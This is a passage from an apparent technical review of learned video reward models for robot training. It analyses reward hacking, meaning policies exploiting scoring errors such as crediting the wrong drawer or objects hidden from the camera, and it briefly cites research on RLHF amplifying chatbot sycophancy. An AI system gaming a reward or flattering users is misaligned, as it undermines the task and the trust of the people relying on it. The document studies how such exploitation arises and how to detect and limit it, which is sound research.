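| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting success that the images contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Crediting a scene that merely looks close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
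| Missing a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Uncertainty about an object that is partly hidden | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The first two causes make a score too high, and together they account for 60% of the failures under GPT-5 but only 24% under SOLE-R1. Typically, a gripper hid an object from the camera and the model incorrectly detected a lift, or the gripper came near an object and the model incorrectly detected a grasp. Policies learned to produce these scenes. This resembles the 2017 gripper case, except that a model rather than a person judged the scene. The fault lies in the model's perception, since nobody had trained GPT-5 on faulty labels for these tasks.

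This happened even though Gemini was prompted to avoid overestimating and told that the previous estimate might be wrong and that progress could fall.

Perceived success can overstate exploitation because it uses the highest progress estimate in each attempt. If a model mistakenly estimated 90% progress on one frame in 20, at random, an attempt of 20 frames would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one such estimate. Even a policy that had learned nothing would then have fairly high perceived success and low true success, and would count as reward hacking. Comparing the final policy's scores with those of the random starting policy would rule this out. The review of individual attempts partly rules it out, because it found policies that reliably produced the misleading scenes.

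Results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro may also not hold for newer models. In tests by Liang, Lin and colleagues, OpenAI's later GPT-6.1 Sol seldom gave failed attempts high scores, although no policy was being trained on its scores.

### SOLE-R1's own failures

SOLE-R1 most often failed by missing progress. A button press or the release of a latch can happen between two of the images it scores, or behind the gripper, so the score stays flat when the robot should receive credit. When it was unclear whether a gripper held an object, SOLE-R1 tended to give a low estimate. This makes the score harder to exploit but also withholds reward for near misses that would have been useful steps. Some policies hovered by an object, repeatedly tapped a handle or kept regrasping it without moving it.

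Those behaviours were not exploitation, because their scores stayed low. They could easily be mistaken for it on video, since a policy with nothing to learn from may also repeat itself.

Schroeder and colleagues also found that SOLE-R1 sometimes gave undeserved moderate scores when a gripper was only near a handle or an object was only lined up with its target. The training labels may be partly responsible, since the distance formula gives credit for getting near. These scores usually stayed well below 100%, which limited the damage. The researchers warn that policies can still exploit errors in unfamiliar situations, and that a real robot needs separate safety limits.

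They also retrained the model with parts of its training removed and repeated the policy experiments. This is better evidence about causes than the comparison with GPT-5, because the base model, the learning algorithm and the amount of computation stayed the same.

- *No written reasoning.* Success fell and more failures became signal-limited. The score reacted late to small changes, such as fingers closing on an object.
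- *No real failures.* The model learned from expert videos and reversed clips only. Reward hacking increased substantially, with policies hovering near objects or hiding the failure from the camera.
- *No general training in spatial relations and change over time.* Success fell and reward hacking increased, and the score became more sensitive to the camera angle.

The second result matters for most reward models trained on action-free video. Reversed clips contain only images of competent work, and the policies reached states that don't appear in them. TimeRewarder, which reversal seemed to help, also gave its policies a true success signal.

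### Full marks for the wrong object

Liang and colleagues recorded a different sort of failure when they compared Robometer with RoboReward on a real robot arm. They used each reward model to train a pretrained policy, π0, with a method that leaves π0 unchanged and learns which random inputs to feed it. After about 45 minutes of practice, or 10,000 steps, success had risen from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward.

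RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object. This rewarded the mistake and, because the experiment also used the score to detect success, ended the attempt before the robot could correct it. Faulty detection was even more harmful in a two-stage task, where the reward model decided when to move on to the second stage. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

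RoboReward's scale gives the lowest score for handling the wrong object, so the error was in how the model applied the scale, not in the label.

It is less clear whether the policy exploited the mistake. Liang and colleagues say the rewards reinforced incorrect behaviour, but π0 already moved wrong objects before this training, and they do not report whether it did so more often afterwards. Overall success rose in the first task, so RoboReward's errors slowed learning without reversing it. Luo and colleagues built their three-drawer task to count such wrong-object failures directly.

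The size of the gap is also uncertain because each success rate comes from only 20 trials, with 17 successes (85%) against 11 (55%). If the two policies were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in 12. The two-stage result, 14 successes against 4, would be much less likely to arise by chance. Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, used the smaller RoboReward model, which had ranked attempts slightly better than the larger one in their own tests but had done worse on RoboReward's benchmark.

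In a further experiment, policies were trained on a fixed mixture of expert and poor recordings. RoboReward often scored poor attempts highly, so its scores worked only about as well as a sparse reward. This is noise in the reward rather than exploitation, because a policy that learns from fixed recordings cannot try new actions and find new mistakes in the score.

### Letting an untrained model choose the data

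In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also used scores to select data. They trained versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on videos from 24 sources, with elapsed time as the label, and compared them with the original model.

The researchers collected 60 attempts by an existing policy for each of four real tasks. The reward model scored up to ten frames from each attempt, and the attempt's score was the average of the three highest. The researchers copied the best attempts several times, cut good ones off shortly after their peak and discarded the rest. The policy then learned by imitating what remained. The table shows successes out of 60 new attempts.

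| Task | Before | Data chosen by untrained Qwen3-VL | Data chosen by the trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 23 (38.3%) | 27 (45.0%) | 34 (56.7%) |
| Stack a can on a cube | 26 (43.3%) | 19 (31.7%) | 33 (55.0%) |
| Open a drawer | 28 (46.7%) | 11 (18.3%) | 37 (61.7%) |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 5 (8.3%) | 57 (95.0%) | 53 (88.3%) |

Selecting attempts with the untrained model cut success by 11.6 percentage points on the can and 28.4 on the drawer. The researchers chose the attempts that the model rated highest, and on these tasks it evidently rated some poor ones too highly. The policy never received a score or searched for one, so it did not exploit the model. Choosing the highest-rated attempts is a weak form of optimisation, limited to the 60 attempts that already existed. Using the three highest frame scores also favours attempts with a few overrated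 frames.

With 60 attempts per result, the loss on the can could easily be due to chance, unlike the loss on the drawer. On the tissue, the untrained model's data gave the best result. A tissue hanging out of a box may be easier to recognise than a drawer that is open far enough, though Wu and colleagues do not test this explanation. Testing the untrained model only on the tissue would not have revealed the problem with the drawer.

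Wu and colleagues also ran ordinary trial-and-error training in simulation. They developed one of the four models they ranked, but their ranking of the other three is useful because they didn't build those.

| Source of reward | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| No further training | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| Wu and colleagues' progress model | 58.9% |
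| True reward from the simulator | 60.7% |

Robometer again did better than RoboReward, this time the larger version, but the differences are small and each figure comes from one training run. The policy got slightly worse after training with RoboReward or TOPReward. Without the scores these two models gave the final policies, we can't tell whether this was exploitation or noise.

Wu and colleagues checked whether the policy had learned to exploit their own reward model, a test that most of the other studies lack. They froze the model and tested it on attempts from before and after the policy's training, 80 in all. Exploitation should have reduced the score's agreement with the simulator on the later attempts, but agreement increased, with AUROC (a measure of how well a score separates good cases from bad) rising from 0.874 to 0.950. This is evidence against exploitation in this experiment,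 but training had raised success by only about three points, so the policy had not changed much.

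## When successes and wrong-object failures rise together

Wu and colleagues tested for exploitation by checking whether their reward model still agreed with the simulator after training. A policy can pass that test and succeed more often than before, while also learning to act on the wrong object. Luo and colleagues showed this in October 2026 with CriticHack, the study with the three-drawer task.

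They trained a policy against a frozen reward model, then counted its successes and failures from the simulator's record. As a control, they trained the same starting policy with a ground-truth reward, which measured how far open the middle drawer was at the end as a share of the required 54 mm. The task, learning algorithm and amount of practice were the same, so any consistent difference between the results must come from the reward.

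The starting policy had learned from demonstrations and never trained on a learned reward. In 512 test attempts it succeeded 88 times (17.2%), pulled the wrong drawer and failed the task 72 times (14.1%), and failed in some other way 352 times (68.7%). Each training run then gave it 5,040 practice attempts. The reward was the probability of success that Robometer estimated at the last of its eight images.

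| Reward used in training | Runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Under Robometer, wrong-object failures rose along with the success rate, which climbed from about 17% to 27%. Someone who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that the reward worked. Wrong-object failures rose by at least 9.2 points in each of the five Robometer runs and by at most 4.1 points in the five control runs. Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result. Across all eight runs per reward, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 5,000 times.

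Over the eight Robometer runs, about half of the gain in success came from attempts that opened the middle drawer but also pulled out the upper one. The share of attempts that opened only the middle drawer, as intended, rose by 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 under the true reward.

The published recipe, which Robometer uses for training on real robots, has another problem. It subtracts 1 from the reward at each step, adds the progress score, and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. On drawer attempts from a separate set of runs, that threshold triggered for 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of successes. It also triggered earlier for the failures, at step 236 on average instead of 295, so pulling the wrong drawer stopped the per-step penalties sooner.

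Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different drawer layout and a second starting policy, which was a less clean starting point because it had already trained on scores from both reward models. Under Robometer, success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures rose by 3.8. Under a true reward for each bit of progress, success rose by 13.3 points and wrong-object failures fell by 1.6. The researchers also compared attempts from identical starting conditions before and after training, and found that most new wrong-object failures came from attempts that had previously failed in some other way. Across five runs, 189 of those earlier failures became wrong-object failures and 302 became successes. Nearly equal numbers of attempts switched between success and wrong-object failure, with 45 going one way and 50 the other.

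### The same policies on a real arm

The researchers then ran the first starting policy and six of the trained ones on a physical robot arm, without further training. They had built a full-scale cabinet to match the simulated one. Each row below covers 120 attempts, and each row for trained policies combines three training runs.

| Policy | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | 13 (10.8%) | 10 (8.3%) |
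| Trained with Robometer | 21 (17.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| Trained with the true reward | 24 (20.0%) | 12 (10.0%) |

Before the first trial, the researchers chose the difference in wrong-object failures between the two trained groups as their main outcome. The difference was 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25. The rise in wrong-object failures therefore carries over to a real robot, though its size is uncertain. The evidence that successes also rose is weaker, since a gain of 8 successes in 120 attempts could be chance.

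### Why the reward model looked accurate

Before training, Robometer looked good at this task, with an overall AUROC of 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts. That figure is a weighted average of its AUROC against the 72 wrong-object failures, 0.539, and against the other 352 failures, 0.914, so it can hardly reveal a problem with wrong-object failures. Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. Something close to this happened in the experiments with the second starting policy. Over 20,992 attempts, Robometer's AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures was 0.372, worse than guessing, while its overall AUROC was 0.813. Of the 16 attempts it scored highest, 13 were wrong-object failures.

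Luo and colleagues used Robometer to rescore 3,584 attempts under changed instructions. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell to about 0.01, so the model does use the instruction. But when the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer still scored opening the middle one higher. Attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.747, up from 0.679 under the correct instruction, while attempts that had opened the upper one averaged 0.602. RoboReward also scored the middle drawer higher, but by a smaller margin, with 4.91 out of 5 against 4.83 for the upper one.

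The problem also occurs outside drawer tasks. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot told to put an onion in a big pot left the onion on the table and placed an egg on the pot. The two RoboReward models gave this 4 and 5 out of 5, and two versions of Qwen3-VL without reward training both gave it 5. *TrustRoboReward* presents a competing model and selected this example because that model correctly gave a 1.

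Robometer did well in the tests by Liang, Lin and colleagues, where few failed attempts scored as high as a typical completed one. Training with it can still make wrong-object failures more common, because such a failure only has to score higher than what the policy would otherwise have done, even if it scores lower than a success.

### Which outcomes become more common

The mathematics behind that claim starts from a common way of limiting how far training can change a policy. A KL penalty charges the policy for departing from its starting behaviour. Write π₀(τ) for the probability that the starting policy produces the rollout τ, and π(τ) for the trained policy's probability. Training then tries to maximise

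Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β Σ π(τ) log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)],

where r(τ) is the rollout's reward. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the two policies behave identically and grows as they diverge. A large β holds the policy close to its start, so 1/β measures how strongly training pushes towards high reward.

This problem has an exact solution, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a short proof. Consider the policy

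π*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(τ) = β log[π*(τ)/π₀(τ)] + β log Z. Substituting this for r(τ) turns the quantity to be maximised into

β log Z − β Σ π(τ) log[π(τ)/π*(τ)].

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is a KL divergence from π*. It is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the same formula for language models as an update of prior beliefs, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

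Training of this kind therefore multiplies each rollout's probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The table applies this to the drawer task with 1/β = 1, assuming that every rollout receives Robometer's mean score for its type.

| | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting share | 17.2% | 14.1% | 68.7% |
| Mean score | 0.64 | 0.61 | about 0.18 |
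| Weight, exp(score) | 1.90 | 1.84 | 1.20 |
| New share | 23% | 18% | 58% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common, and low-scoring failures less common, even though Robometer scores successes slightly higher than wrong-object failures. For small 1/β, each outcome's proportional growth rate is its mean score minus the mean over all rollouts. The overall mean here is 0.32, which gives rates of +0.32 for successes, +0.29 for wrong-object failures and −0.14 for low-scoring failures. The small difference in score between successes and wrong-object failures matters little because both score far above the overall mean.

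Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, found the same condition for chatbots that learn from human preferences. Under weak optimisation, agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common if answers that agree get a higher mean reward than answers that correct the user. They also show that the exact change in an outcome's share is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its starting share, so reweighting cannot increase an outcome that the starting policy never produces, however high it would score.

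Training can produce new behaviour, which limits how well the formula describes it. Luo and colleagues tested the formula by reweighting the starting policy's 512 drawer attempts with their actual scores, choosing β so that the mean score rose by as much as it had in training. For Robometer, reweighting raised successes by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2, while training raised them by 10.0 and 10.2. For the true reward, reweighting raised successes by 14.3 points and lowered wrong-object failures by 2.5, while training raised them by 14.5 and 1.9. The formula explains why the two rewards had different effects, but it underestimated the growth in wrong-object failures for both.

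### When success falls as well

Scores vary within each type of outcome, so the averages in the table don't show whether enough training would solve the problem. If every success scored 0.64 and every wrong-object failure 0.61, it would, because wrong-object failures would peak at about 37% of attempts, when 1/β is around 9, and then give way to successes. When scores vary, the result depends on which type of outcome the few highest-scoring rollouts are, because exp(r/β) puts more and more of the weight on them as 1/β increases.

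If wrong-object failures receive the very highest scores, strong optimisation moves the policy from successes to failures, and the success rate drops. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which a faulty reward gives its highest values to poor outputs that are rare at first. As optimisation strengthens, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 because better outputs also become more common, then falls to 0.40 as the poor outputs replace them.

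Luo and colleagues observed the collapse in a simpler version of their experiment. The drawer policy is a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a short sequence of movements. The researchers froze it and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences as the policy's input. In two runs, the selector came to favour the noise sequences that Robometer scored highest. Successes fell from 22 to 8 in 128 attempts and wrong-object failures rose from 22 to 107, while the average score rose from 0.33 to 0.79. Selectors trained on the true reward reached 112 successes with one wrong-object failure, so the 24 sequences did include good choices.

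The formula describes a selector with so few options much better than a full policy. Luo and colleagues trained 20 selectors on Robometer or on LIV, an older model that scores how well an image matches a sentence, using both the drawer task and a cube-stacking task. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the runs. In the 26 settings where they could apply the formula, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures was 0.89. They again matched the strength of optimisation to the reward gain in training, so this doesn't test whether anyone could predict the size of the change in advance.

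A simpler calculation, which doesn't require such matching, takes the difference between the mean score of wrong-object failures and the overall mean. For the drawer selectors trained on Robometer, this difference had a correlation of 0.80 with the change in those failures, compared with only 0.10 for the AUROC of successes against wrong-object failures. Both correlations are imprecise because this group has only five runs, but the comparison fits the theory.

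### Three predictions made before training

The stacking task is a stricter test. The robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy, which is either blue or a slightly different red. A trial succeeds if the bright red cube rests on the block without the gripper touching it, and is a wrong-object failure if the decoy does so instead.

The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it mostly chose a cube by its position. Swapping the two cubes therefore largely swapped which one it stacked. A policy that picks one position more often picks the other less often, so stacking the decoy replaces stacking the target. On the drawer task, by contrast, training could turn any unsuccessful attempt into a pull on the upper drawer.

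Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever cube was there. Before training, Luo and colleagues made a prediction for each of three arrangements:

- *Target first, near-red decoy second.* The favoured position held the decoy, so they predicted more wrong-object failures. These rose from 20% to 69% of attempts.
- *Target second, near-red decoy first.* The favoured position held the target, so they predicted no increase. Wrong-object failures fell from 18% to zero.
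- *Target first, with training on both decoys.* With the blue decoy, Robometer's score depended more on which cube the robot had stacked than on where it came from. The policy made one choice of position for both colours, and on average Robometer favoured the target's position. They predicted no increase, and wrong-object failures again fell from 18% to zero.

With a true reward for stacking the target, wrong-object failures disappeared in all three arrangements. The third result is especially informative because the target's share of the stacks rose by 52 points with the near-red decoy, whereas a simpler version of the theory, applied to each decoy colour separately, predicted that it would fall.

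The same reward model, with the same error, can eliminate wrong-object failures in one arrangement and more than triple them in another. The effect depends on the scene and on what the starting policy tends to do. This may explain why Liang and colleagues report that a real robot trained with Robometer learned to avoid moving the wrong object, a result that does not contradict the drawer result.

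### A check that comes before training

Because the rule uses only the starting policy's attempts, Luo and colleagues turned it into a check with four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with.

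The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. Nine studies used it. The comparison is with all attempts in the drawer studies and with successful stacks in the stacking studies. "Re-rendered" refers to a corrected reward, which resets the other objects in the scene before scoring.

| Study | Mean score, wrong-object failures | Mean score, competing attempts | Predicted increase? | Wrong-object failures, before and after |
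| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second starting policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
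| Stacking, target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first, both decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

The prediction was correct in all nine studies, judged by whether wrong-object failures rose more than they did under the true reward. The researchers made seven of the predictions before training. The other two were for the drawer studies that trained on Robometer's success estimate alone, one from each starting policy. The nine studies are not independent, because they cover only two tasks and two reward models, and several share a starting policy. The check also predicts the direction of the change but not its size. In the drawer studies, the smallest gap, 0.07 for the recipe, went with one of the largest increases.

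In step 4, a person has to judge which attempts compete with each other, because the reward model cannot determine this. In the second stacking arrangement, wrong-object failures averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34. Someone who used the drawer task's comparison would have rejected this reward, even though it eliminated the failures. Luo and colleagues chose the right comparison because they had studied how the starting policy picked its cube.

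Step 2 requires labels, which can come from a simulator or, where there isn't one, from a person watching a few hundred videos. For the real drawer, the researchers applied the check to videos of the starting policy's 120 attempts. Robometer gave the wrong-object failures 0.59 on average, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall, so the check would have rejected Robometer. The labels also need a separate category for attempts on the wrong drawer. If nobody thinks to add one, those attempts are grouped with the other failures and the comparison can't be made.

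### Scoring the scene with the other objects put back

Training more gently with a reward that the check has rejected does not solve the problem. In the runs from the second starting policy, wrong-object failures rose at every checkpoint as the policy moved further from its start, by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points. Another idea was to score each attempt under both instructions and subtract the upper-drawer score from the middle-drawer score. Because Robometer barely distinguishes the two instructions, the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

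Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise success from attempts that the simulator had labelled, then used it as the reward. It gave the second starting policy's wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.05, below the overall mean of 0.12. Training with this reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing those failures. This supports the explanation, but the classifier needed hundreds of labelled attempts at this particular task.

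Their main fix needs no outcome labels. After each practice attempt, the simulator restores the scene as it was in each of the eight images, then returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its original position. It leaves the robot and the named object as they were, redraws the images and passes them to the unchanged Robometer. If the robot pulled the upper drawer, the new images show its arm in the same place but the upper drawer back where it began, so the pull no longer looks like progress.

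On the drawer task, this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as the true reward did. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had tripled wrong-object failures, this reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained with this reward in simulation succeeded about as often as those trained with ordinary Robometer, but had 13 wrong-object failures in 120 attempts, compared with 29.

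Two controls show that the reset itself matters. When the researchers drew the images again without moving anything, the three stacking runs ended with 47 to 91 wrong-object failures in 128 attempts. In the second control, they gave zero reward whenever any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. That rule was far too strict for the drawers, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had moved another drawer that far. Training with this rule cut successes from 88 to 25.

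The reset requires a simulator that stores the full state of the scene, so this method can't score practice on a physical robot. The reset also removes evidence of damage. If a robot opens the correct drawer and knocks a glass off the cabinet, the new images show the glass back on top, and the attempt scores as well as a careful one.

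## Ways to limit exploitation

Putting the unnamed objects back removes only one source of false credit. Engineers can also intervene earlier, by changing the recordings and labels that train the reward model, or later, by changing how the policy earns reward and what people check during practice.

### Failures in the training data

Liang and colleagues measured how much comparisons and recorded failures contribute to Robometer by leaving them out. They tested each version on recordings from new scenes at three institutions.

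| What the model learned from | VOC | Kendall's τ | Average score of successes minus that of failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress labels and comparisons, without recorded failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress labels, comparisons and recorded failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Adding failed attempts doubled agreement with the true ranking of attempts, but VOC fell by one hundredth. A builder who looked only at VOC would have preferred the version without failures.

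About two thirds of the gain in τ came from comparisons that needed no recorded failures, such as those between a successful video and its rewound copy. Recorded failures mattered more in a smaller experiment, possibly because the training and test attempts came from the same simulator. Comparisons raised τ from 0.63 to 0.74 in that experiment, and adding 1,929 failed attempts raised it to 0.92. Policies trained with the reward that included failures learned two to four times as fast as policies with a sparse reward.

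Synthetic failures are easy to produce but only partly resemble real ones. Tian and colleagues argue that altering successful attempts cannot reproduce the failures of a robot that reacts to its own mistakes. For example, a robot that misses a handle may close its gripper on air, pull, and try again from a worse angle. When Schroeder and colleagues left real failures out of SOLE-R1's training but kept the reversed clips, their policies exploited the score more.

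Collecting real failures takes robot time and can damage hardware. Tian and colleagues ask researchers to publish the failed attempts they now discard, which would cost much less than collecting new ones.

Training on more failures doesn't help enough if they are the wrong kind. Robometer learned from many failures and still scored the wrong drawer almost as highly as the right one. Luo and colleagues recommend adding hard negatives, which here are recordings of the same action performed on another object in the same scene. They did not train a reward model this way, so we can't tell from their work how many such recordings it would take.

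The closest test used a small success classifier trained on 384 labelled drawer attempts, 91 of them successful. Policies at various stages of development produced 288 of the attempts, and some of those policies had trained on a learned score, so the classifier had seen the kind of failure that such training produces. Used alone, the classifier raised success by 15.8 points without adding wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score raised success by 15.5 points, so Robometer added nothing measurable. A new drawer layout might need new labels.

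### Labels from stages and events

Better recordings don't help if the labels still measure elapsed time. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in shirt folding, the label for a fully flattened shirt could range from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the operator had taken to flatten it.

Their remedy is to have people mark where each stage of the task starts and ends. Write a₁, a₂ and so on for the average share of a recording that each stage takes up, calculated over all recordings. A frame in stage k then gets the label

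y = a₁ + … + aₖ₋₁ + aₖτ,

where τ runs from 0 to 1 within the stage. The end of a stage therefore has the same label in every recording.

One of the earlier drawer videos lasts a steady 10 seconds, and another lasts 20 seconds, including a 10-second pause at the handle. If stage 1 ends when the robot starts to pull and stage 2 ends when the drawer is open, stage 1 takes up 40% of the steady video and 70% of the other. The average shares are therefore a₁ = 0.55 and a₂ = 0.45. A half-open drawer had time labels of 0.70 and 0.85 in the two videos, but its new label is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.775 in both. During the pause, however, the label still rises from 0.16 to 0.55, because labels within a stage still depend on time. Shorter stages reduce this error, but marking them takes longer.

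Chen, Yu and colleagues tested the resulting reward model, SARM, on 36 real attempts at folding, split equally among successes, partial successes and failures. SARM sorted 35 correctly, compared with 27 for ReWiND, which uses time labels. When trained without rewound clips, SARM sorted only 30 correctly, but its error on held-out demonstrations was slightly lower (0.008 instead of 0.009), so choosing between the two versions by that error would have favored the worse one.

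The researchers then used SARM to decide which recorded moments a policy should imitate. The policy folded a flattened shirt in 83% of attempts and a crumpled one in 67%, compared with 8% and 0% for plain imitation. These results are good evidence for the labels but provide little evidence about exploitation, because the policy was not trained by trial and error to raise its score. SARM also takes the robot's joint positions as input, so video alone is not enough to train it. The researchers excluded recordings with serious mistakes, so the stage labels include no real drops or recoveries from them.

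It is hard to say how much progress remains after a robot drops an object, so *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) labels drops with comparisons instead of numbers. If a cup slips from the gripper, people can agree that the robot is less far along than just before the slip or after it picks the cup up again. The model learns from these comparisons between moments in the same recording, and from time labels on ordinary successful recordings.

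For a moment t between a drop and a recovery, the loss is

[pₜ − min(p_before, p_after) + m]₊²,

where p is the predicted progress, m is a required margin, and the plus sign means that negative values count as 0. Suppose the model predicts 0.6 before the drop, 0.55 just after it and 0.5 after the recovery, and m is 0.1. The loss is then (0.55 − 0.5 + 0.1)², or about 0.02, and it disappears only when the prediction after the drop falls to 0.4 or lower. Similar rules cover a robot that stalls, one that never gets beyond a certain point, and one that loses progress for good.

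To find out which part of the training mattered, Nie and colleagues used different versions of the reward model to train policies on four long simulated tasks. They averaged success over the whole practice period, which favours fast learning.

| Training of the reward model | Average success during practice |
| --- | --- |
| Time labels | 19.6% |
| Time labels and comparisons between whole attempts | 19.4% |
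| Time labels and comparisons around events | 36.7% |
| The same recordings, with the event loss switched off | 19.1% |

The last row shows that the extra recordings alone did not produce the gain. The second row appears to conflict with Robometer's results, where comparing whole attempts helped a great deal, but Liang and colleagues measured whether the model ranks finished attempts correctly. A reward based on changes in the score also depends on when the score drops, and comparing a success with a failure doesn't identify when the failed attempt went wrong.

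Event comparisons aren't enough on their own either. A model that continued training on event comparisons alone satisfied the most constraints, but its predictions varied by only 0.002 over an attempt, which is far too little to guide a policy. Training with time labels as well kept the scale of the predictions from collapsing.

On real robots, policies trained for half an hour with Event2Reward succeeded 60.0% of the time on three insertion tasks and 90.0% on three simpler ones. Policies trained with Robometer, adapted with the same ten recordings per task, succeeded 37.8% and 81.7% of the time. Marking the events took a person about a minute per task. The much larger starting dataset was drawn from about 100,000 raw recordings. GPT-5.6 Sol annotated it twice, and people annotated it independently. All the policies also received a true reward for finishing the task.

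Many errors remain even with the event labels. On new failed attempts in which the robot lost progress and never regained it, the jointly trained model satisfied 54% of the constraints, compared with 42% for the model trained on time labels alone. Nie and colleagues also report success rates without counting exploits, so their results are more direct evidence of faster learning than of resistance to exploitation.

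### Checking one step at a time

*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) replaces an overall progress score with a small reward program for each step of the task. A language model, GPT-5.5, divides the task into steps and writes the programs. During practice, the system stores the current step number and gives it to the policy, and only that step's program rewards the robot. When a trigger condition suggests that the step may be complete, a smaller VLM compares the current image with the first one to check whether it is. If so, the robot receives a one-time bonus and the system switches to the next program.

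For the drawer, the steps might be to reach the middle handle, grip it and pull. A robot hovering at the handle could get the bonus for reaching it only once. Because the VLM answers only when the trigger fires, the robot also has fewer chances to be rewarded for a false alarm than it has with a detector that checks every image.

Across 75 simulated tasks, policies trained from scratch with RoboStep's rewards had an average success rate of 49.0%, compared with 11.8%, 8.1% and 4.4% for policies rewarded by the progress models SOLE-R1, RoboReward and Robometer. This comparison greatly favours RoboStep, because its reward programs read positions and distances from the simulator, while the progress models receive only images. A fairer test, on a smaller set of tasks, used the same reward programs throughout. Rewarding all steps at once gave 42.8% success, while rewarding only the current step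 gave 67.8%. When the policy did not receive the step number, the gap shrank, with success rates of 40.2% and 46.9% respectively.

Replacing the VLM with exact rules based on the simulator's state raised the 75-task average from 49.0% to 58.8%, so the VLM's mistakes reduce performance. The VLM did better than the rules on cloth and fluids, where outcomes such as a finished fold are hard to define by rule. The main remaining danger is a wrong "yes" from the VLM, which gives the robot the bonus and moves it on to a reward for pulling a handle it may not be holding. Zhang, Yi and colleagues add a way to return to an earlier step after a setback, but it depends on detecting that the step's conditions no longer hold.

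### Lowering scores on the agent's own attempts

Even a well-trained reward model will receive unfamiliar images as the policy practices. PROGRESSOR, from Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), keeps training the reward model while the policy learns. For images from the policy's attempts, the model's target is 0.9 times its current estimate, a method Ayalew and colleagues call push-back. The model also continues to learn ordinary time labels from expert videos, which keeps its scores for expert-like images high.

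Suppose an empty pull mistakenly scores 0.9. If the model reached its target exactly at each update, seven updates would reduce the score to 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The exploit would earn less reward as the policy used it, even if no one had identified it. This resembles ProgAgent's correction and the classifier in Rank2Reward.

Ayalew and colleagues tested PROGRESSOR as the only reward on six simulated table-top tasks. Push-back helped most on opening a door and hammering, where telling expert behaviour from a poor attempt takes more precision. It seems to have hurt performance on the easiest task, reaching a target. The policy performed well on that task after a tenth of its practice and then got worse, but it declined less without push-back. The researchers suspect that the model had started to penalise good behaviour because it came from the agent.

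As in ProgAgent, successful attempts lower the scores too, and the risk is greatest for a good solution that no expert video contains. Exempting attempts that an independent measure has confirmed as successful would be one precaution. Push-back also changes what the score means during training. A falling average could mean a worse policy or a stricter model, so tracking the score requires a frozen copy of the original model for comparison.

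### Paying only for new progress

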